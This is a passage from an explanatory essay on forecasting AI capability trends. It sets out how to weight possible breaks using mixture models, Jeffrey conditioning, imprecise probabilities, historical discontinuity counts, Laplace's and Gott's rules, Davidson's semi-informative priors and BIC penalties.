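The open share makes it harder to learn from data. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the frontier then gains 25 points. If the open 10% was all on a slope of 25, the result was 9.6 times as probable under that slope as under the old one, and the old slope's share falls from 90% to 48%. The old slope's share instead rises to almost 100% if the open 10% was all on slopes that can't explain the result. The same data can therefore support anything from strong doubt about the old slope to near certainty. To learn more, the forecaster has to narrow the set that q comes from, for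 instance by limiting how much of the open share can go to any one slope.

### Treating the trend as uncertain evidence

Standard Bayesian updating assigns probability 1 to whatever is learned. A forecaster who treated a scaling law as evidence of this kind would be certain that it would keep holding, and so would again give a break zero probability. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on evidence that falls short of certainty. In his example, a gambler knows that a horse called Mudrunner runs well on muddy ground. Seeing a cloudy sky makes the gambler more confident of mud, and therefore of a win, without making either certain.

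*Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) gives the formula for *Jeffrey conditioning*:

P*(A) = Σ P(A | Eⱼ) P*(Eⱼ).

The Eⱼ are cases that cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and the stars mark probabilities after the new evidence. In the ECI example, the cases are "trend holds", "faster" and "slower". Suppose reports of delayed data centres lead the forecaster to change the weights on these cases from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The chance of gaining at least 25 points then falls from 16% to about 8%.

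Jeffrey's rule uses the same arithmetic as a mixture, but it applies only if the evidence leaves the forecast within each case unchanged. If the delays also convinced the forecaster that even a faster path would bring only 24 points, the old 73.8% would no longer apply. The rule doesn't supply the new weights, so the forecaster has to judge how far a news report should move them.

The condition can fail in ways that are easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Weisberg's counterexample about a red jelly bean in deceptive lighting, and AI benchmarks can produce the same problem. Suppose a high score makes a forecaster more confident that progress has sped up. If they then learn that the test questions had leaked into the training data, their confidence should drop. But before the score came out, learning of a leak would not have changed their view of the pace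 of progress. If they apply Jeffrey's rule only to "sped up" and "didn't speed up", they will still treat the leak and the speed-up as unrelated after seeing the score, so learning of the leak won't lower their confidence. They can avoid this by treating each combination, such as "sped up, with a leak", as a separate case from the start.

### Countless breaks and tiny probabilities

One objection to keeping breaks in the forecast is that people can always imagine more of them. A war could cut off chip supplies, a government could ban large training runs, or a new type of model could make existing ones obsolete. If each gets a small probability, together they might leave little probability that the trend continues.

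Steinhardt's *The "Other" Option* shows that a long list of alternatives can add up to a large probability. Asked which basketball player would average the most points per game in a particular NBA week, Steinhardt named five stars and left 23% for everyone else. Someone else won, and Steinhardt decided that 60% to 70% would have been right. In an earlier season, even one of the six best scorers led in only 10 of the 18 weeks he checked. By contrast, when he predicted the top film at the box office one weekend, about ten films had a following but only three had a realistic chance, and all the others together deserved perhaps 1%.

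The length of the list therefore matters less than the combined probability of the items on it. Steinhardt's basketball example shows how the many unlikely candidates on a long list can add little. If each of the five stars is three times as likely to win as each of the 25 next-best players, the stars have a combined 37.5% chance. Adding 30 more players, each a quarter as likely to win as the average of the first 30, lowers this to 30%, and the hundreds of players further down the list make little difference.

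An ECI forecaster also doesn't need a separate component for every cause. A chip shortage, a funding crisis and a ban would all slow the score's growth, so they can share the "slower" component. Thinking of another cause of slower growth may be a reason to raise that component's weight a little.

Sometimes a forecaster thinks of an outcome that no component covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rule for adding it, which keeps the ratios between the old possibilities and gives the new one a share relative to them. If the worked mixture gained a plateau component half as likely as the slower one, the weights would become 67%, 19%, 9.5% and 4.8%. The forecaster still has to choose the new component's share.

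Another objection is that nobody can tell whether a small probability is accurate. A trend has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years if its chance of breaking each year is 5%, and an 82% chance if it is 1%, so even twenty unbroken years wouldn't clearly show which figure was right. AI trends are much younger than that. CeSIA's textbook adds that major shifts are rare and that departing from recent patterns takes strong evidence.

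These reasons justify modest weights and rough numbers, but not a weight of zero. Under the logarithmic score, giving 1% to something that deserved 2% lowers the score by 0.69 if it happens, while giving it zero lowers the score infinitely. Small errors in the weights also change the forecast little. In the worked mixture, moving one percentage point of weight from the trend to the faster slope raises the chance of gaining at least 25 points by only 0.7 percentage points. Even skilled forecasters have been overconfident about AI progress. According to the same textbook, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected scores on one AI benchmark to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. Scores reached 68%, which the superforecasters had considered extremely unlikely.

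### Allowances for surprise that predict nothing

A more damaging objection is that saying "something unexpected might happen" doesn't change what anyone forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this on AI models in *Is Capability a Liability?* They gave up to 30 language models the early part of a series as plain numbers and asked for five percentiles of its future values. The series, all of which grew fast before the growth broke, were COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas up to the end of 2005, and consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation.

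More capable models made worse forecasts. The rank correlation between a model's ECI score and the quality of its forecasts was −0.54 for COVID-19, −0.67 for housing and −0.59 for hyperinflation. The stronger models detected the growth and extrapolated it more strongly, which pushed their upper percentiles far above what happened. In simulations, the effect disappeared when the growth before the crash was linear.

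The researchers then told the models that the trend "may or may not continue". The correlation barely changed for COVID-19 (−0.60) or hyperinflation (−0.50), but weakened to −0.26 for housing. In one case, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

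Naming the subject worked better in some cases. When the models had the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and performance rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models now did better. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked directly. A forecaster can apparently know what might break a trend and still not allow for it.

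The subjects were language models, and people may respond differently to such a reminder. Merrill and colleagues also chose these three datasets because their trends had broken, which makes aggressive extrapolation look worse than it usually is. But the same pattern appeared in measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, for which they used every season with adequate data. Scores based only on whether a value would pass some threshold did not reveal the problem, because they did not measure how far the upper percentiles were above the outcome.

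A mixture avoids this weakness only if each component has its own weight and distribution. For example, putting a 10% weight on an average gain of 8 points changes the forecast's percentiles, which just writing "progress may slow" doesn't do. Each component also needs a named measure, because measures don't all speed up together. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed a break.

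### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners don't assign weights at all. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, and to spend less time debating exact probabilities. They compare this to planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which should be thorough even if officials consider such a crisis unlikely. They also recommend deciding in advance which developments would trigger a rethink of the plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

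People who disagree about whether AI progress will speed up may still agree on what a government should do if it does. They can work on that response without first agreeing on how likely a speed-up is.

But deciding whether to spend money on preparation requires a probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the ECI frontier gained 25 points or more in a year. It is worth buying if the chance is above 1%, so the trend-only forecaster at 1.7% and the mixture forecaster at 16% would both buy it. If the measure costs $100 million, the threshold is 10%, and only the mixture forecaster would buy it. Scenario lists are therefore most useful for cheap preparations against large losses. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgement about probability, but nobody can score it afterwards.

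### Ranges of probability

A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the formal version, in which a person holds a set of probability distributions. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are the ends of the range, and the person updates each distribution separately on new evidence. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) shows that the ε-contamination model is one way to build such a set.

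Suppose the ECI forecaster keeps 10% on the slower slope but can only narrow the faster slope's weight to between 10% and 30%, leaving the rest for the trend. The chance of gaining at least 25 points is then between 9% and 23%. Bradley's *Imprecise Probabilities* presents methods like this as a better way to represent severe uncertainty than standard probabilities. A single figure of 16% could come from centuries of data or from a guess, but the range at least shows how much the forecast depends on the faster slope's weight.

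Critics object that using a range of probabilities can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one ticket costs $15 and pays $100 if the frontier gains at least 25 points, and another costs $80 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Buying both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first ticket's expected payout is only $9 if the probability of that gain is 9%, and the second's is only $77 if the probability is 23%. A forecaster with a range of 9% to 23% who considers each ticket separately and insists on an expected profit at every probability in the range would refuse both. Defenders of ranges reply that this argument relies on too strict a standard of rational choice.

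Evidence can also make a range of probabilities wider, a problem known as *dilation*. For example, a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a forecaster gives a probability of 10% to 40% that unpublished results broke the trend. A colleague who has seen both the coin and the results says that either the coin landed heads and the trend broke, or it landed tails and the trend held. Heads and a break now have the same probability, so the forecaster's probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 40%. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether a different updating rule, or limits on which sets of distributions are reasonable, could avoid or reduce the problem.

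Ranges still help identify which decisions depend on the weights. With a range of 9% to 23%, the $10 million measure is worth buying at either end. The $100 million measure has a threshold of 10%, which falls inside the range, so the forecaster needs a better estimate of the break weight before deciding.

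## Choosing the weight from past breaks and from the trend's age

The worked mixture gave 20% to a faster slope and 10% to a slower one, but those weights were only examples. A forecaster with no theory of what drives AI progress can still estimate a starting weight from how often other technologies' trends have broken, or from just the length of time the present trend has held.

### Counting jumps in other technologies

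AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. It looks for "discontinuities", sudden advances far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity.

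AI Impacts counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the researchers judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to fall outside any plausible continuation of it.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
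| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor from 1987. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

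AI Impacts went looking for trends that seemed likely to have jumped, so the 32% isn't the chance that an ordinary trend will jump. The group calls its figures a loose upper bound. Some of the histories also cover thousands of years, so the 32% isn't a yearly rate. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

About 1.4% of new data points in the historical trends were large, robust jumps. If new models set six ECI records a year, and each record had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the yearly chance would be about 8% instead of 0.1%. Most of the historical trends moved far more slowly than AI does, and the data don't show whether the chance of a jump depends on the time passed or on the number of new records.

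The count also depends on which curve the researchers fitted. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for this.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no jump of ten years or more, and neither did accuracy in the ImageNet image-recognition contest when the neural network AlexNet won it in 2012. Grace points out that two trends aren't many. Another pattern in the data weakly supports a low rate in AI. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. The ECI and the time horizon measure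 something closer to overall performance than to a single feature.

### Starting from a general list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had a "big" discontinuity.

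Sempere's standard was looser than that of AI Impacts. He guessed that about a third of his twelve would pass the stricter test, which left four technologies out of 50, and rounded this to 10%. To estimate the timing, he measured how long the technologies with big discontinuities had taken to reach the first one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year. (He left out printing, which would have stretched the average with centuries of earlier history.)

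His prior therefore has two parts. A technology has a 10% chance of being the kind that jumps, and if it is, it has a 1% chance of jumping each year. Over ten years, this gives

0.10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 1.0%.

For AI, Sempere raised the two figures to 30% and 2%:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 5.5%.

That is a penalty of about 1 to 17. It is nearly six times the historical figure, and the whole increase comes from judgement. Sempere wrote that he hadn't made the adjustment in a principled way and that more thought might change it substantially.

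Other people had been using lower numbers. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than about ten years' progress as rare on measures that people care about. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.) In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate where a figure of 5% kept coming up, Sempere objected that his base rate for big discontinuities was much higher. Part of such a gap can come from mixing up time periods, because his 24% covers the whole history of a technology and a ten-year forecast needs a much smaller number.

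Readers of Sempere's post questioned the guess that a third of his cases would pass. One described the AI Impacts project as a series of filters. People suggested technologies that might be discontinuous, the researchers dropped the weak suggestions after a quick look, and only then did they collect data. The 32% is the share of the remaining trends that passed this last stage. Sempere's quick judgements resembled the earlier filters, so 32% was not obviously the right correction. Eight of his technologies also appeared in the AI Impacts study. Excluding one doubtful case, three of the other seven (43%) had large and robust discontinuities in that study, which suggests that a third might be too low.

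But some of Sempere's entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each. Sempere replied that three out of eight was about what a true rate of 32% would produce. He also split his list by breadth and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. With only 50 technologies, a real difference could easily fail to show up.

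They also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Sempere had given as a possible reason to expect more jumps in AI. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), ten times as many as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had introduced only a few months earlier. One commenter considered GPT-3 almost a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI had extended a known scaling law and the law had held. Another answered that the relevant measure was how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity compared with the trend over time, and that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant. A third possibility was that GPT-3 had followed the trend in perplexity but jumped in reasoning or writing code.

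GPT-3 could therefore have followed its scaling law and still broken a capability trend. On one standard test of text prediction, it seems to have been one or two years ahead of the earlier trend. Someone making a two-year forecast would notice a break of that size, but it is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required.

### What a count of jumps leaves out

Ten years of progress is an enormous jump when a trend rises quickly. At 14 points a year, the ECI frontier would have to jump 140 points at once, from 160 to 300. Only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The 10-point jump in the earlier example is less than nine months of progress. In the discussion of GPT-3, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, one commenter estimated that even a secret $1 trillion American project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

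These historical counts therefore cover only the most extreme upward breaks. Sempere's 5.5% can be one part of a ten-year break weight, but the forecaster still has to add the probability of smaller jumps, changes in slope and every kind of slowdown.

A change in slope can matter a great deal without producing a jump. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that the ECI's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. If both figures are right, the frontier was about 19 points above the old line by December 2026, which is a little over two years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' method wouldn't have detected this gap because it built up over many models.

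Judging at a glance, Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 that had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

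In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one of the sharp changes coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The share of trends with sharp changes, 15 out of 38, is also hard to turn into a yearly rate because the histories differ so much in length. If each had lasted 200 years, the yearly chance would be about 0.25%. The ECI, however, had a large change in slope within its first few years.

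The researchers in these studies were not looking for slowdowns and did not count them, but the data contain some long ones. After the pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. After the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a larger ship for apparently forty years. Both plateaus followed very large jumps. A forecaster who used the AI Impacts figures as a complete base rate would give such plateaus no weight.

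### Laplace's rule

The second method uses only the trend's age and needs no data on other technologies. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how likely an unbroken run is to end, given only its length. His usual example was the sun, which had risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a trend that has held every year so far.

Let *p* be the unknown chance that the trend breaks in any one year, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. A trend survives *N* years with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this is 1/(N + 1). The average chance of surviving N + 1 years is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a trend which has already survived N years will survive another, (N + 1)/(N + 2). The chance of a break in the next year is what remains:

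P(break next year) = 1/(N + 2).

After seven unbroken years, the chance of a break in the next year is 1/9, or 11%. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster multiplies the chances of surviving each successive year and subtracts the product from 1. After N unbroken years, the chance of a break within *t* years is t/(N + t + 1). For seven past years and two future ones, that is 2/10, or 20%.

Counting in months changes the chance to 24/109, or 22%, because seven years are 84 months and two years are 24. The gap is much wider for short records. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want the chance of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67%, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

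They disagree because "every value of *p* is equally likely" means something different for a year than for a decade. The first seismologist began with a 50% chance of a quiet decade and the second with only 9%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice by letting the trials become shorter and shorter. For a trend of age *a*, the chance of a break within the next *t* years then settles at

P(break within t) = t/(a + t).

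Both times can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one. A trend has an even chance of breaking before it reaches twice its present age.

### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula another way. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he reasoned that he had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special time, so his visit was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's existence. By the same reasoning, if a trend has age *a* and will last a total time *T*, the fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend breaks within the next *t* years if T is at most a + t, that is, if a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

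The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows how Laplace's and Gott's arguments are connected, and that the effect doesn't require the trend itself to become sturdier. The trend's hazard rate, the chance of a break in the next period, could be the same every year. The forecaster doesn't know that rate, and each year without a break is evidence that it is low.

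This affects long forecasts. For a seven-year-old trend, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of a break in the next year. If that chance stayed the same every year, the trend would have a 74% chance of breaking within ten years. The formula gives a lower chance, 10/17 or 59%, because surviving the early years is evidence that the trend is more durable.

Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and the essay criticises people who answer every AI forecast by pointing out that exponential growth must level off some day. Alexander agrees that it must, but replies that it needn't do so just when someone is making a forecast. The essay cites past forecasts of solar power and birth rates that repeatedly expected a trend to flatten too soon. Someone who considers AI progress a complete mystery should, in Alexander's view, start from Lindy's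 law. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives an age of seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two more is

2/(7 + 2) = 22%.

The essay describes this as expecting the trend to last "on average" another seven years, but that is true only of the median. Under this formula, the mean remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extraordinarily long. Ord gives the more general form, in which the chance of surviving another *t* years is

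(a/(a + t))^α.

Gott's formula has α = 1. Setting α to 2 makes the mean remaining life equal the present age and raises the chance of a break within two years to 40%. The same exponent applies if the unknown hazard rate grows in proportion to the trend's age, as it might if each further year of growth were harder to pay for than the last. In another model, a trend's health moves up and down at random and the trend ends when it reaches zero, which gives α = ½ and a chance of 12%. So "it will probably last about as long again" can mean a 22% chance of a break, if the median remaining life equals the present age, or a 40% chance, if the mean does.

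### When the clock starts

Alexander's version of the rule counts the time since a trend last changed shape. The ECI trend last did so in April 2024, about 2.7 years before December 2026. The chance of another change within two years is then 2/4.7, or 43%, almost twice the earlier figure.

The answer depends on the starting point. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February 2026, and a trend measured from then is only ten months old.

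| Clock starts | Age in December 2026 | Break within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, using Alexander's seven years | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| April 2024 (ECI) | 2.7 years | 27% | 43% | 65% |
| February 2026 (log-perplexity) | 10 months | 55% | 71% | 86% |

These rows refer to different measures, so they could all be right. But a forecaster who wants a single number for "AI progress" could pick almost any of them. The formula's estimate also jumps after a new break, because the trend's age resets. On the day after a break, the trend's age is almost zero, and the formula gives a chance close to 100% of another break within a year.

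Restarting the clock throws away the years before the last break. Sevilla and Erdil have a version that keeps them. If a fixed period of *T* years contained *S* breaks, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is

1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

With no past breaks, this formula is the same as the one for age. Treating the seven years as one record that contains the 2024 break gives 1 − (9/7)⁻², or 40%. That is close to the 43% from restarting the clock and far from the 22% from ignoring the break. A second break in the same record would raise the figure to 53%, still far from near certainty. However, this method assumes that breaks happen at the same rate throughout the record, which might not hold if the new way of making progress is less stable than the old one.

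*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post by the researcher Tom Davidson, suggests that when no starting date is clearly right, a forecaster should choose several plausible dates and average the results. With equal weights, the three two-year figures in the table average 45%. Averaging avoids relying on one carelessly chosen date, but the result depends heavily on which dates the forecaster includes.

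### Can age alone predict anything?

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed. Gott's reasoning about a random moment is correct for someone who knows that a thing is in progress but doesn't know its age. Half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. Once the forecaster learns the age, the relevant comparison is with other things that reached the same age, and the answer depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. Writing Π(x) for the chance, before any observation, of lasting at least *x* years, the correct formula is

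P(break within t) = 1 − Π(a + t)/Π(a).

This agrees with Gott's formula only for one choice of Π. Caves concludes that a forecaster should use the formula only when nothing identifies a typical time scale.

In 1996, Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won the World Series since 1917. It gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Caves calculates that giving every major-league team the same chance each season would have produced 26%. The estimates differ because Gott's rule ignores the number of teams in the league, which sets a time scale for winning.

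AI has time scales too. Suppose a forecaster is sure that money for larger training runs will run out by the eleventh year of the trend, and considers every earlier end date equally likely. After seven years, at most four are left, so the chance of a break within the next two is 50%, compared with 22% under the rule. Other knowledge can lower the chance, such as knowing that developers have already paid for the next two years of data centres. The rule is therefore a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the causes of the trend, and most people who forecast AI know something about them.

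Gott's rule has done well in tests, but the tests are less impressive than they sound because the rule's predictions are so wide. According to Ord, Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper came out in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the rule's 95% range. That range puts the remaining lifetime between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, that is between about two months and 273 years.

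Ord also proves that if someone uses a thing's age as the estimate of its remaining life, and does so at every point of every life, the estimate is too high exactly as often as it is too low. This holds even for people, whose lifespans don't follow Lindy's law. The rule would give an 80-year-old another 80 years and a two-year-old another two. Almost every individual estimate is bad, even though the errors balance across the whole population, so that balance is little help to a forecaster with only one AI trend.

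A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives another reason to doubt that we see a trend at a random moment in its life. People don't ask about the arrival of AGI at a constant rate, and many more of them ask as it gets closer. If their number doubles at regular intervals until the event, half of everyone who ever asks does so in the last interval. Similarly, if the number of people studying a capability trend doubled every year, a typical one of them would be about a year from its end, however old the trend was. But the argument works only if the event stops people asking, and a change in the slope of the ECI would probably attract more forecasters.

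### Adding what is known about similar trends

Laplace's rule gives a trend a 50% chance of breaking in its first year, before any evidence has come in. Gott's formula is worse, since it makes an immediate break certain for a trend of age zero. Davidson (2021) noted in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's rule works badly for AGI. Applied from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. The rule's estimate is still too high decades later, because it started absurdly high and the failures since then have only partly reduced it.

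Davidson keeps the structure of the rule and lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the date from which to count,
- what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year,
- the probability of the event in the first trial,
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast that probability falls when nothing happens.

If the first-trial probability is 1/M and there are *v* virtual successes, the probability for the next trial after *n* uneventful ones is

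1/(M + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case M = 2 and v = 1. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that a new AI trend will break in its first year. After seven unbroken years, the chance for the next year is 5.9% with one virtual success, 4.2% with half of one, and 9.3% with ten. A high v suits a forecaster who was already confident about how often such trends break and so learns little from one more trend. Davidson favours values of v between 0.5 and 1 for AGI.

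With one virtual success, the formula for several years ahead is almost as simple as Gott's:

P(break within t) = t/(b + a + t), where b = M − 1.

The forecaster in effect adds *b* years to the trend's age. If the first-year chance is 10%, *b* is nine. The table shows the results for the three starting dates.

| Chance of a break in a trend's first year | Years added | From 2019 | From April 2024 | From February 2026 |
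|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge (Gott) | 0 | 22% | 43% | 71% |
| 20% | 4 | 15% | 23% | 29% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| 5% | 19 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last three columns give the chance of a break within two years. With a first-year chance of 10%, the choice of starting date changes the answer by six percentage points instead of 49, because a short record can no longer push the estimate towards certainty. The first-year chance now matters most, as Davidson also found for AGI.

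Davidson chooses it by listing several groups of similar cases, deriving a rough limit or estimate from each, and weighing them by how relevant they seem. For AGI, one group was ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build. Another was famous mathematical conjectures, which had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. The estimates and limits ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50. His preferred value, 1 in 300, gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% from Laplace's rule. After he allowed for other definitions of a trial and other uncertainties, his overall estimate was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%.

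A forecaster of AI trends has at least as wide a range to choose from. Sempere's historical rate suggests 1% or less, but only for giant upward jumps. The ECI's short history, with one large change of slope in a few years, suggests 20% or more. Using that change to set the first-year chance and also counting it as a past break in the record would use the same evidence twice. The 5% and 10% rows are a compromise between these two kinds of evidence, and no dataset determines which row to use.

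The definition of a trial can also matter. If breaks become more likely with each doubling of compute, and compute keeps doubling at the same pace, counting doublings gives the same answer as counting years. But if developers are about to fit four years' worth of doublings into two, *t* in Gott's formula becomes 4 instead of 2. For a trend that is seven years old, the chance of a break within those two years then rises from 22% to 36%. Davidson's estimates for AGI rose by a factor of two to four when he counted researchers' time or compute instead of calendar years, because he expected both to grow quickly.

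A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, argues that a first-trial probability makes no sense because there is no clear-cut first trial, and calls the result "useless". This objection is strong for AGI, which nobody could realistically have built in 1956, but weaker for capability trends, because a forecaster could in principle collect many young trends and count how many broke within a year. Nobody has yet done this for AI benchmarks, so the first-year chance is still a judgement. Davidson is open about this, and the formula at least lets other people see which judgement they would have to dispute.

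### The direction and size of the break

Alexander used the 22% in an argument with people who expect AI progress to level off. But the formula covers every way the trend could end, including an acceleration. If slowdowns and accelerations are equally likely, the chance of a slowdown within two years is 11%. That chance is lower still if the next break will probably be an acceleration, like the last one. Neither Laplace's rule nor Davidson's version of it estimates how likely each kind of break is.

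How the probability of a break is split between faster and slower slopes can matter more than the total. Gott's formula, counted from April 2024, gives a 27% chance of a break within a year, close to the 30% in the worked mixture. That mixture gave a 16% chance of gaining at least 25 ECI points in a year. If the faster slope gets 5% and the slower one 25%, the total is still 30%, but the chance of such a gain falls to about 5% (0.70 × 1.7% from the trend plus 0.05 × 73.8% from the faster slope).

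The formula also needs a definition of a break before it can use a trend's age. Suppose a forecaster counts only changes that at least double or halve the slope. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the ECI's slope slightly less than doubled in 2024, so the trend's age is still counted from 2019 and the chance of a break within two years is 22%. By the later estimate, the slope more than doubled, from 6 to 14, so the age is counted from 2024 and the chance is 43%. A small revision to old data nearly doubles the break weight. A lower threshold would avoid this particular problem, but it would count more minor bends as breaks, and these have little effect on a forecast.

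Timing has a similar effect. The mixture applied the new slope from the first day of the forecast, but the age formula gives the chance of a break at any time before the forecast date. If the slope rises from 15 points a year to 28 halfway through a one-year forecast, the expected gain is 21.5 points instead of 28, which is still within the 7 to 23 points that hold 90% of outcomes when the trend continues. A forecaster who uses a weight from the age formula in a mixture therefore has to spread the possible breaks over the whole period, which leaves less probability on extreme outcomes than the break weight alone suggests.

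## Statistical penalties for curves that bend

Gott's formula gives trends of the same age the same chance of breaking, whether the scores have stayed close to a line or scattered widely around it. Statisticians can use the scores themselves by fitting a straight line and a bent line to the same data and comparing the two. The bent line always fits at least as well, because a bent line with no change in slope is a straight line. A fair comparison therefore has to penalize the bent line for its extra flexibility, which amounts to a penalty on breaks.

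### What a bend costs

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is one of the most popular ways to set the charge. *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* gives it as

BIC = −2 ln L + M ln N,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, M is the number of parameters the model has to estimate, and N is the number of data points. Lower is better. Half the difference between two BICs, as a power of *e*, approximates the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other.

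A straight line with random scatter has three parameters: a starting level, a slope and the size of the scatter. *Trendy*, a program that looks for bends in the activity of genes, counts two more for each breakpoint, because the model has to estimate both its date and the new slope. Two extra parameters add 2 ln N to the BIC, which multiplies the odds by

e^(−(2 ln N)/2) = 1/N.

With 20 data points, the bent line starts at odds of 1 to 20, or a break weight of 4.8%. It reaches even odds only if it makes the data 20 times as probable as the straight line does.

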